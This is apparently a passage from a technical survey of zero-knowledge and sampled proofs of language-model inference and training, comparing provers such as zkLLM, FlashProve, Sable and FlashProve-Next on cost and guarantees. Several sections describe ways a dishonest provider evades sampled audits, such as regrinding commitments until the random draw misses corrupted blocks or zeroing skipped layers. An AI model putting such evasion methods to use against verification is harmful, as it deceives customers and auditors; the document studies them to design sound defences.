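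zkLLM (2024), by Sun and colleagues, used sumcheck for the matrix products, lookups for most other steps and a separate protocol for attention. In its largest test, it proved one pass of LLaMA-2-13B over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an A100 GPU, after spending 986 seconds on committing to the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388.3 seconds for LLaMA-2-7B, which has about half as many parameters. The proof was 183 kilobytes long and took 2.36 seconds to check.

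Developers of later systems disagree about how much zkLLM proves. Gailly and colleagues write that it covers only parts of the computation, such as softmax. Solberg writes that it proves whole models but does not define the exact integer result a server should produce.

### The 18-day estimate

Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate from an earlier paper, TOPLOC, that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply and another 23 days for commitments. The estimate multiplies both of zkLLM's times by 2,000:

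803 s × 2,000 = 1,606,000 s ≈ 18.6 days

986 s × 2,000 = 1,972,000 s ≈ 22.8 days

The provider makes the commitment once per model, because it fixes the model's weights, which don't change between tokens. The 803-second proving time already covers 2,048 tokens. Neither time should therefore be multiplied by the number of tokens.

The prover can wait until the reply is finished and then cover every position in one pass, as in Sable. Karvonen and colleagues use the same shortcut in their method, where the verifier reruns the model on the finished text.

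zkLLM can prove a 2,000-token reply in one pass, in about 13 minutes, if the prompt is at most 48 tokens long. A 2,000-token prompt would roughly double the proving time, or slightly more because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length.

The prover must also show that the model would have chosen each token in the reply. For the most likely token, this means comparing its score with the score of every other token in the vocabulary, which has 152,064 entries in Qwen2.5-32B. If each comparison takes one lookup, this adds about 0.6% to the 26 million lookups per token in Sable's proof. The 18-day estimate is therefore too high by a factor of nearly 2,000 for short prompts.

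### Proving GPT-2

zkGPT proved GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, about 165 times faster than ZKML's hour. Solberg notes that the zkGPT paper doesn't state how many tokens this covers. Gailly and colleagues say that it covers one, and that the implementation is only partial.

DeepProve proves a complete reply. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of small models from Google, and each proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. Its developers report that this is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. At 174 tokens per minute, each token takes about a third of a second, so DeepProve is about 63 times faster than zkGPT if zkGPT's 21.8 seconds cover one token.

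Part of this speedup comes from covering more tokens in one proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested DeepProve's prover with 32 processor threads and 16-bit numbers. Increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens made proving take about 1.8 times as long, so the time per token fell by a factor of 4.4. Much of the work evidently depends on the model's size rather than the length of the text.

These tests were much slower than the developers' own. Proving a 16-token text took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2, or about 9 tokens per minute, and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. If proving time kept growing at the rate measured between 4 and 32 tokens, each extra token would take about 2.2 seconds. Even for very long texts, the speed would then stay below 30 tokens per minute, so the rest of the gap to 174 tokens per minute probably comes from different hardware, number formats or software versions. Gailly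 and colleagues also reached 1,855 tokens per minute by dividing the work among several machines, which shortens the wait without necessarily reducing the total work.

NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so different machines can work on different layers. Wang measured proving times for complete transformer layers only up to a width of 128, at which one layer took 94 seconds on a CPU. For GPT-2, which has a width of 768, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer with a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all twelve layers. This projection assumes that a GPU does the elliptic-curve work 15 to 30 times as fast as a CPU.

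The projection also relies on a surprisingly low proving time for the MLP. Wang reports 6.3 seconds at any width from 64 to 768, because the circuit always has 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) rows. But an MLP in GPT-2 has 4.7 million weights, so each row would have to account for at least 36 multiplications. The attention circuit, by comparison, uses 4.2 million rows at a width of only 256. This suggests that the MLP circuit may not cover the full matrix products, in which case GPT-2 would take much longer to prove than projected.

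### FlashProve

In November 2026, two systems proved inference for much larger models. Anthropic built one of them, FlashProve, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops blockchain proof systems. Its test model was a publicly released 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

FlashProve runs on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The full model doesn't fit, so the prover keeps the weights in about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory and sends them to the GPU in layer-sized pieces. Batching helps because each transfer then serves several requests. Razzaq lists speeds of 17.4 tokens per second for a single request, 111 for a batch of 24 and 123 for a batch of 64. The batch of 64 has only 11% higher throughput than the batch of 24, takes nearly nine minutes to finish instead of under four, and doesn't run reliably on an 80-gigabyte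 card.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that each request gets an 18.78-megabyte proof. Checking it takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and still takes 17 seconds on 24. The client also downloads, once, a 6.5-megabyte commitment that takes the provider about 39 minutes to compute.

FlashProve's developers compared it with vLLM, a production engine running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM on average and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. These ratios imply that each vLLM GPU processed about 8,000 tokens per second on average and 10,500 at the heaviest load. According to Song, the baseline is prefill, in which the engine reads text without generating any.

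FlashProve's rate of 111 tokens per second refers to tokens the model reads, mostly from text the client already has. By default, a proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens and shows only that the one token after it is the model's most likely continuation. An optional mode checks every token of a finished reply against a looser standard, which doesn't require each token to be the most likely one.

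Proving a long reply takes far more GPU time in the default mode than in the optional mode. Suppose a client sends a 512-token prompt and gets a 512-token reply. In the optional mode, one proof covers the whole reply and takes about 9.3 seconds of GPU time in a batch of 24. In the default mode, the client needs 512 proofs. If each takes the same 9.3 seconds, the reply takes 79 minutes of GPU time. The client also has to download 9.6 gigabytes of proofs and spend nearly two and a half hours checking them. The 18-day estimate counts a full pass for every token, which is correct for this mode.

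The overhead also falls when the baseline includes generating the reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that engines read tokens three to five times as fast as they generate them. By that estimate, serving the example request would take two to three times as much GPU time as reading the same 1,024 tokens. This would lower the overhead in the optional mode from 72–94 to 24–47. In the default mode, the overhead would be between 12,000 and 24,000.

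FlashProve has more formal support than any other prover for language models. Its developers proved in the Lean proof assistant that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones except with negligible probability, and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that provably accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. A person still has to check that the Lean statements match what the developers intended.

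### Sable

Sable, also from November 2026, proves smaller models but covers more of each reply. Solberg tested it on one RTX PRO 6000, a professional GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. A 4,096-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds to generate, costs 6.4 cents, and is about 141 megabytes. A 16,384-token proof takes 397.5 seconds, costs 28 cents, and is 362 megabytes.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
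|---|---|---|
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens of the reply that one proof checks | One by default, all in a looser mode | All |
| Checks random sampling | No | Yes |
| Detects a reply cut short | No | Yes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time on one core | 21 s | 18.8 s for 4,096 tokens |

Most of Solberg's tests used random tokens as the prompt and let the model generate 16 more. The results are still realistic because the prover does the same operations whatever the text contains. A run with a Wikipedia prompt took 92.3 seconds. A run in which the model sampled its tokens at random took the same time, because checking the sampling added only 304 lookups to more than 100 billion.

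Results vary more between models. Qwen3-32B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-32B but has 64 attention heads per layer instead of 40, and its proof takes 121.8 seconds. Proving four texts together takes 485.7 seconds, so batching saves almost no time for this model. The extra attention heads account for some of the difference from Qwen2.5-32B. The prover also ran out of memory for the recorded GPU operations that it normally replays for each layer, but Solberg found that replaying them saves little time at this size. Solberg couldn't fully explain the rest of the difference.

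The prover can probably be made faster. Before building it, Solberg estimated from operation counts and the GPU's published speed that 4,096 tokens would take 37.7 seconds. The real prover takes 2.45 times as long, partly because the GPU is often idle between thousands of tiny steps. For 16,384 tokens, where those steps matter less, it takes 1.56 times as long as predicted. If the 4,096-token proof took the predicted time, its overhead against Solberg's own engine would fall from 50 times to about 20 times.

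Checking could become faster too. Only 1.3 of the 18.8 seconds go to compiled code, and most of the rest goes to Python. Solberg expects a fully compiled verifier to take a few seconds.

Recursion could shrink the proof, and Solberg's newer measurements make this look easier than before. Each BLAKE3 step takes 1.3 microseconds in large blocks, compared with the earlier figure of 2.8, so proving all 4.2 million steps in the verifier would take about 5.5 seconds instead of 12. Solberg still has to build the circuit for the rest of the verifier's arithmetic.

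### One proof, many overheads

Sable's overhead of 50 is relative to the 1.86 seconds that Solberg's engine takes to run the model. The engine takes 1.30 seconds to read the 4,096-token test text and produce the first new token, then 37.4 milliseconds for each of the other 15. SGLang takes 0.46 seconds to reach the first new token and about 0.6 seconds for the rest, so the overhead relative to SGLang is about 87.

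These ratios apply to a long prompt with a very short answer. Generating a token takes much longer than reading one, but Sable's proving time depends almost entirely on the total number of tokens. If that total is fixed, a longer answer therefore slows the baseline but barely changes the proving time. The last two rows of the table estimate this effect for a text split evenly between prompt and answer, using the generation speeds that Solberg measured.

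| Baseline for the 92.5-second proof | GPU time per request | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, reading only | 0.46 s | 201 |
| Solberg's engine, reading only | 1.30 s | 71 |
| SGLang, 16 new tokens | 1.06 s | 87 |
| Solberg's engine, 16 new tokens | 1.86 s | 50 |
| SGLang, 2,048 new tokens, 32 requests at once | about 4 s | about 23 |
| Solberg's engine, 2,048 new tokens, one request at a time | about 75 s | about 1.2 |

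The overhead of 1.2 applies to a GPU generating one reply at a time, which no busy provider would do, so it is not a useful guide to cost. With 32 requests at once, each reply takes far less GPU time, so the overhead rises to about 23. Proving four texts together would lower it to about 16.

FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 should be compared with Sable's in the "SGLang reading only" row, because both baselines leave out generation. Sable's overhead in that row is 201, or 138 when it proves four texts together. Sable therefore has the higher overhead, even though its headline figure of 50 is lower than FlashProve's 72.

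### Time per parameter and token

Dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and tokens gives a measure that doesn't depend on a serving engine. For zkLLM, 803 seconds divided by 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens is 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. For mixture-of-experts models, Solberg counts only the parameters used for each token, which is 16.2 billion for Maverick and 3.3 billion for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

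| System and model | GPU | Tokens | Proving time | Picoseconds per active parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 253.1 s | 0.48 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 0.75 |
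| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 6.27 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 181.9 s | 3.36 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 265.7 s | 4.91 |

Solberg's comparison leaves out Qwen3-32B, which has 32.8 billion parameters. The same calculation for that model gives 0.9 picoseconds for 4,096 tokens and 1.2 for 16,384, so the range of 0.48 to 0.75 makes Sable's dense models look somewhat better than they should.

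On Qwen2.5-32B, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM by this measure. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100. If proving speed rose in proportion to the number of cores, the extra cores would account for a factor of 3.5, leaving a factor of 11 to 18. The newer GPU's higher clock speed would reduce the remaining factor. But some of Sable's largest steps already use over 80% of the GPU's memory bandwidth, so extra cores can't speed them up much. Determining the hardware's exact share would require running both provers on the same GPU.

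Much of the remaining gain comes from faster arithmetic, at the expense of longer proofs. zkLLM commits to its data with elliptic curves and uses numbers of about 255 bits, while Sable uses hashes and 31-bit numbers. Sable's 141-megabyte proof is about 770 times as long as the 183-kilobyte proof that zkLLM produced for LLaMA-2-7B, and FlashProve's is about 100 times as long as zkLLM's.

Zero knowledge probably explains little of the gap between Sable and zkLLM. FlashProve hides the weights, as zkLLM does, and is still about as fast per active parameter as Sable is on Qwen2.5-32B. FlashProve benefits only slightly from shorter texts. At 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096, Sable's proof of Qwen2.5-32B would need about 15% fewer lookups per token.

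Batching matters more for FlashProve than for Sable, because FlashProve needs many requests to make good use of each transfer of weights, while Sable already spreads each transfer over a longer text. A single FlashProve request takes 58.8 seconds, or 3.5 picoseconds per active parameter per token, about five times Sable's figure for a single text.

Since the two provers have similar figures, FlashProve's overhead is lower mainly because its baseline uses the GPUs less efficiently. Solberg estimates that an RTX PRO 6000 proves about as fast as an H100, so neither system has a large hardware advantage. SGLang reads nearly 9,000 tokens per second on one GPU with a model of 32.5 billion parameters. FlashProve's baseline, a vLLM server, reads 8,000 to 10,500 per GPU with only 16.2 billion active parameters, so it does about half as much computation per second.

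Mixture-of-experts models are the hardest to compare. Sable takes 6.27 picoseconds per active parameter for Qwen3-30B-A3B, nine times its figure for the dense model Qwen2.5-32B. Counting all 30.5 billion parameters lowers the figure to 0.68, almost the same as for the dense model. FlashProve's figure falls from 0.56 to 0.02 when all 400 billion of its model's parameters are counted. Neither way of counting is right for both systems, because only part of the work shrinks with the number of active experts, and the two models differ greatly in how many of their parameters are active.

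## Proving a random sample instead of everything

A full proof of a language model's reply takes tens to hundreds of times as much GPU time as the reply itself. The prover can do much less work if it commits to the whole computation, waits for a random draw, and proves only the parts drawn. This gives the verifier a weaker guarantee, because the sample will probably catch errors that affect a large part of the computation but will usually miss a small one.

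### What a sample can catch

The prover first runs the model, cuts the computation into blocks and commits to the values that pass from each block to the next. The verifier then draws k blocks at random, and the prover proves that each of them turns its committed inputs into its committed outputs. The prover must commit before the verifier draws the blocks, because otherwise it could compute only those blocks honestly.

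Suppose a fraction s of the blocks is wrong. A single random draw misses the wrong blocks with probability 1 − s, and k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − s)^k. The verifier therefore catches the cheat with probability

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If half the blocks are wrong, ten random draws will include at least one wrong block 99.9% of the time. If 1% are wrong, ten draws will include one only 9.6% of the time, and it takes 459 draws to reach 99%. If one block in a million is wrong, 459 draws will include a wrong block only about once in 2,000 tries.

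A full proof avoids this problem with its error-correcting code, which spreads a single false entry over a large share of the rows. A sampled proof saves most of the work by not encoding the computation as a whole, but an error in one block then stays confined to that block.

### Five blocks out of 163

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tried this on language models with a modified version of DeepProve's prover. They cut Llama-2-70B into 163 blocks, about two for each of its 80 layers. The prover always proves the first and last blocks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer. It also proves three of the other 161, which the verifier draws at random.

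Committing to all the boundaries and proving the five blocks took 1,259 seconds on a machine without a GPU. The proof was 4.6 megabytes and took 46 seconds to check. Running the integer model on a text of at most eight tokens took 13.5 hours because the software used a single thread. The prover overhead is under 3% of that time, but only because the model ran so slowly.

If exactly one of the 161 blocks is wrong, a random sample of three has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of including it. Lim and Yong calculate that if a provider repeated the same cheat, it would take 37 separate audits to reach a 50% chance of catching the provider and 160 to reach 95%.

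The cost of larger samples was measured on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 47 blocks, 45 of which can be sampled. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the number of blocks sampled.

| Blocks drawn | Time to commit and prove | Chance of catching 1 wrong block | Chance of catching 23 wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 s | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 159 s | 4.4% | 77% |
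| 5 | 277 s | 11% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 325 s | 22% | 99.98% |
| All 45 | 1,256 s | 100% | 100% |

Sampling is an inefficient way to find a single wrong block. With five draws per audit, it takes nine audits on average, or about 2,490 seconds of proving, twice as long as proving everything once. If a cheating prover corrupts half the blocks, one audit with five draws detects it almost as reliably as a full proof and takes 22% of the time.

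Sampling therefore works best against a provider who wants to save money. Skipping half the layers or running a cheaper model saves computation by replacing much of it, which makes many blocks wrong. A saboteur may need to make only one block wrong, by altering the values at one point and computing everything after it honestly.

Lim and Yong also proved several requests together. Most of the prover's work depends on the model's weights, so doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens increased proving time by only 4%. Proving twelve short requests in one run took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 for twelve separate proofs. But the twelve requests share a single draw, so the verifier gets one chance to catch a cheating provider instead of twelve.

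### Checking one path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further and drops the proof system. The prover hashes all the values computed inside the model into a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random output value and asks for the values and weights that produced it. It checks that calculation, picks one of the inputs at random, and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt. The prover only has to hash and open values, which takes milliseconds for LLaMA-2-7B, compared with over six minutes for zkLLM.

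The verifier follows a path because checks at random places often miss a substituted model. In experiments, the substituted model's values usually differed noticeably from the original's only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass.

This protocol guarantees much less than a proof does. The analysis covers only a provider who honestly runs a different model and submits that model's values. Several attempts to forge better-fitting values failed, but they tested only particular attacks. For language models, a forger can tamper with the output in subtler ways that checking a random path would very rarely detect, and protecting against every possible forgery remains an open problem. The opened values also reveal parts of the model, so the current protocol doesn't suit a provider with secret weights.

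### Who draws the sample

If a small random sample is chosen by hashing the prover's own commitments, the prover can change those commitments slightly and hash again until the sample misses the blocks it computed incorrectly. Deriving challenges this way is still safe for a full proof, because each forgery attempt succeeds with a probability of perhaps 2^-100.

Lim and Yong carried out this attack on GPT-2. They falsified the values at one boundary, which made two of the 25 blocks wrong, and kept changing those values until the draw missed both blocks. A fair draw of ten blocks would include at least one of the wrong ones 65% of the time. The attack took three attempts on average, each lasting 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

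If a prover can make Q attempts, its chance of success is at most Q(1 − s)^k. To keep this below a target ε, the number of samples must be at least

k = log(Q/ε) / −log(1 − s).

FlashProve-Next, Song's system for sampled proofs, is designed to keep the error to 2^-40 even if a forger makes 2^64 attempts. At s = 0.5, each sample halves the forger's chance, so this takes 64 + 40 = 104 samples. Reserving half of the permitted error for other parts of the proof adds one more. The system draws 105 samples from each of three separate pools (the processing of the input, the computation behind the generated tokens, and the choice of each token), for a total of 315.

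With an outside source of randomness, the prover can't test draws on its own machine. Song then allows for only 2^30 attempts and accepts an error of 2^-20, which takes 51 samples per pool instead of 105. Part of this drop comes from the weaker target. As the table shows, outside randomness alone would reduce the number to 71.

| Wrong share to catch | Own challenges, error 2^-40 | Outside seed, error 2^-40 | Outside seed, error 2^-20 |
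|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 71 | 51 |
| 30% | 205 | 138 | 100 |
| 20% | 327 | 221 | 159 |
| 10% | 691 | 468 | 336 |

By default, the formal guarantee of FlashProve-Next applies only when at least 50% is wrong, so it doesn't cover a provider who gets 49% of every reply wrong. The actual chance of escaping detection changes more gradually with the share that is wrong. A single fair draw of 51 samples misses the errors only 0.5% of the time if 10% of one pool is wrong, but 60% of the time if 1% is wrong. A prover that draws its own 105 samples can keep redrawing until it misses the errors. With 10% wrong, this would take about 64,000 attempts, or 13 minutes at 12.5 milliseconds each.

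An outside seed helps only if someone enforces the order of events. Lim and Yong list what this requires. An independent service has to record exactly one commitment for each request before anyone knows the seed. The provider must not be able to choose among several seeds or restart under a new request number after an unlucky draw. The auditor also needs a rule for providers that stop responding once they see which blocks they have to prove. Lim and Yong's software leaves all of this to whoever deploys it.

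### Proofs of ordinary floating-point serving

FlashProve-Next works with the values an ordinary floating-point engine produced and, unlike Sable and FlashProve, needs no integer model. For each sampled matrix product, the prover recomputes the result from the engine's recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output differs from it by no more than rounding could cause. Each check starts from recorded values, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

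Each product needs its own check because an error bound for a whole layer is too loose. Song's rigorous error bound for a whole layer of Qwen3-0.6B was typically almost 10^88 times as large as the change the layer makes, so any output would have passed. With separate checks for each product, none of about 393,000 honest blocks from two small models failed. When a simulated cheater used 8-bit weights, every affected product failed.

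The provider has to make some changes, although Song describes the serving engine as unmodified. By default, PyTorch lets the GPU keep some partial sums in 16 bits, which put three quarters of the rows tested in two kinds of matrix product outside the permitted error, by a factor of up to 31. Switching to 32-bit sums and 32-bit output scores reduced throughput by 1 to 3%. Adopting FlashProve-Next's rule for choosing tokens at random, which is also required, reduced it by another 4 to 7%. The provider must also record values while the model runs, which reduced throughput by 53 to 85% in the first version and by 1 to 13% in a later one, tested on a different model and GPU.

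Song measured these times for complete replies:

| Model | Samples | GPU | Total time to prove | Time to generate the reply | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 3.84 s | 1,010 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 5.54 s | 103 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | Not reported | Not reported |

Generating the proof took 450 of the 570 seconds in the second row, and preparation took the rest. The proof is 8.4 megabytes and takes 10.8 seconds to check. The test on the larger model used far too few samples to be secure, so it shows only that the software can handle a model of that size.

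The overhead of 103 for proving a sample is higher than FlashProve's 72 to 94 for a full proof. One reason is that the model is small. The number of samples doesn't depend on the model's size, so the overhead should fall for larger models, but Song hasn't measured this with a secure number of samples. The baseline is also slow, because the GPU generates one reply at a time. On the smaller card, the server produced 24 times as many tokens per second when it handled 32 requests at once. If the larger card sped up by the same factor, the overhead against a busy server would be about 2,400.

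Some cheats also exploit the way the checks count errors. Zero times any matrix is zero, so a provider can skip a layer, record its inputs and outputs as zeros, and still pass the check on its matrix products. In one test, a cheater skipped every other layer and saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of the computation counted as wrong. Song therefore counts a block as wrong if the blocks that feed it are wrong, up to three levels back. The paper gives two figures for the share counted as wrong under this rule for the same cheat, 38% and 98.7%, and only the second is above the default threshold of 50%. The 315-sample proof in the table checks back only one level.

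A provider could still use a more elaborate version of this trick. Song estimates that setting the prompt's internal values to zero above the sixth of 80 layers would save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, while only about 4% would count as wrong. Nobody has measured how much this would damage the answers. Song excludes this version from the guarantee because catching it would multiply the proving work by a factor that grows with the number of layers.

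The faster prover needs about 100 gigabytes of memory for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and there is no complete proof yet that it hides the weights. No one has used FlashProve-Next to prove a full reply from a model with 30 billion parameters or more while keeping the model's weights secret.

### Auditing whole replies

A provider can also prove only a random sample of replies, each in full. If R is the prover overhead and p is the share of replies audited, the proofs raise the cost of serving by a fraction pR. An R of 90 is close to FlashProve's overhead at heavy load and to Sable's against a production engine. At that overhead, auditing 1% of replies adds 90% to the cost, and auditing 0.05% adds 4.5%.

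Suppose a provider serves a million replies and secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of them. An auditor checks a random 0.05% of the replies, which is 500. Each has a 99% chance of being honest, so the chance that all 500 are honest is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and the auditor catches the provider about 99.3% of the time.

| Substituted replies in a million | Caught when auditing 0.05% (4.5% extra cost) | Caught when auditing 1% (90% extra cost) |
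|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 39% | Over 99.99% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 1% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of audits and the share of bad replies, and hardly at all on the total number of replies. In this example, a provider with a billion replies needs 500 audits for a 99.3% chance of detection, which would add 0.0045% to its costs. A provider with 10,000 replies would need the same 500 audits, or one in every twenty replies, which would add 450%. Random audits are therefore much cheaper, relative to revenue, for large companies than for small ones.

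In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) built an auditing system on this principle. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply. The method also works when the model is served in floating point. The server logs the scores behind each token choice, and the proof shows how far those scores are from those of a full-precision reference model. Logging and committing to the scores reduced throughput by 1% or less.

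The drawback is that checking a single reply is rarely enough to tell whether the provider cheated. Guo and colleagues set the threshold so that at most one honest reply in 100,000 would be flagged, though they had to extrapolate this rate because they tested only a few thousand honest replies. At that threshold, they detected 42 to 99% of replies from a smaller model but only 1.3 to 10.3% of replies from an 8-bit version of the correct model. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its replies and audits detect 1% of the bad replies they check, it takes about 3,000 audits to catch the provider with 95% probability. With an exact proof, 29 audits would be enough, because it would detect every bad reply it covered.

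The experiments in *IMMACULATE* ran the checking program inside a processor's secure enclave instead of using cryptographic proofs. The program took 400 to 900 times as long there as inference on a GPU, but the system's overall overhead is low because it rarely checks a reply.

The formula pR also leaves out the extra work of making every reply provable, which the provider has to do because it doesn't know which replies the auditor will choose. At the 79% of production speed that Solberg's integer engine reached with 32 requests at once, each reply takes about 27% more GPU time, six times the 4.5% for the proofs. With FlashProve-Next, the extra work is the slower arithmetic and the recording. Song relies on auditing at most 1% of replies to keep the computation for proving close to that for serving. With an overhead of 2,400 against a busy server, the rate would have to be about 0.04%.

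Low audit rates can still deter a provider that cares only about money, if the penalty is high enough. Lim and Yong show that the penalty, multiplied by the audit rate and by the chance that an audit detects the cheat, must exceed the gain from cheating. With exact proofs and an audit rate of 0.05%, the penalty for each detected substitution must exceed 2,000 times the gain. A penalty of just over two dollars is enough if a substitution saves a tenth of a cent, but if a single false reply is worth a million dollars to someone, the penalty would have to exceed two billion dollars.

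### Training

Training is much harder to prove than inference. Each step adds a backward pass and a weight update, and a training run can have a million steps or more, each depending on the one before.

The first proofs of training were for very small models, such as logistic regression. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two later systems for small neural networks. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, so 10,000 steps would take 104 days. The other took about 100 hours to prove that a model had been trained on a standard set of small images using a method that protects the data's privacy. VeriLoRA proves one step of a restricted kind of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter language model in about 250 seconds, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang).

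Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a property of the finished model. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. The score can measure how well the model predicts text, how often it refuses harmful requests, or how differently it treats two groups. The work needed to produce the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took.

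In benchmarks of the main operations on 512-token texts, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover individual operations, not a complete audit. At 131 seconds per text, a test with 1,000 texts would take a day and a half. The proof also doesn't show how the developer trained the model. A developer who used forbidden data or exceeded a limit on computing power could pass any test that the model can pass.

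Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the training run itself. They argue that a developer will accept this only if it adds less than 10% to the cost of training. An earlier estimate put the overhead of a full proof at about 500,000, which would turn a 100-million-dollar run into a 50-trillion-dollar one. Their design therefore relies on sampling:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the model.
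2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results from each layer at every step. Devices on the network cables separately hash the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a consistent record of work that never took place.
3. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer reruns them from stored weights and uses a zkVM to prove that randomly chosen entries in the results are correct.

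The zkVM would have precompiles for 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the proof would refer to the calculation the GPUs actually did. This works only if rerunning a step gives exactly the same bits. The next table gives the estimated cost for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters.

| Part of the design | Added training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making each step exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 GPUs |
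| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program; the current one adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Calculated |
| Proving the sampled steps | Not included | Not yet built |

The total is 2 to 10%, or about 3 to 12% with the current hashing program. These figures apply to one way of dividing the model among machines. Large runs often also split single matrices across the GPUs of one server, and the existing settings that make this repeatable reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training in several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a working proof of concept to take about three years.

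Even a finished system would be limited by the number of steps it samples. If a developer slipped forbidden data into 0.1% of the steps, an auditor would need about 4,600 random samples to catch it with 99% probability. A developer might also train a different model elsewhere and swap in its weights between two steps, which could leave only one false step in the whole run. In a run of a million steps, 1,000 random samples would have a 0.1% chance of including that step.

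## What a proof requirement would cost AI developers and what it would establish

A customer who pays for a named language model cannot see which model answers, so a dishonest provider can run a cheaper one, as Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. Honest mistakes are just as hard to detect from outside. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some scored only 61 to 72% on a rough measure of how closely their tool use matched a reference version. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

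### Who would ask for proofs

Outside evaluators know which model they tested but not which one the public gets. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) lists evaluators among the possible users of proofs, along with customers of routing services, which pass each request to one of several models. For evaluators, the developer would publish one commitment to its weights and prove replies to both evaluators and customers against it. If both sets of proofs pass, both groups used the same model. Proving only the evaluators' replies would not show which model customers get.

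Razzaq lists four other uses that Anthropic names. Developers could detect attackers who tamper with their servers, and readers could check where a text came from. Regulators could enforce a rule that providers serve only approved models. Regulators could also confirm that chips are running inference, which would support rules on the pace of AI development. Constantin connects this work to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the most advanced AI development. Anthropic says only that proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for checking compliance with such rules.

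Proofs could also support claims about work that someone else did with a model. For example, a software developer might say that a leading security model had checked its code for vulnerabilities. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives this example and adds that neither Anthropic nor any other AI company plans to deploy FlashProve.

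### The bill for proving every reply

Suppose a provider keeps 1,000 GPUs busy serving customers and has to prove every reply. The table uses the FlashProve overheads from the measurements above.

| What the provider proves | Overhead | Extra GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies about as long as their prompts, in the looser mode | 24–47 | 24,000–47,000 |
| Very short replies to long prompts | 72–94 | 72,000–94,000 |
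| Replies about as long as their prompts, with one proof for every token | 12,000–24,000 | 12–24 million |

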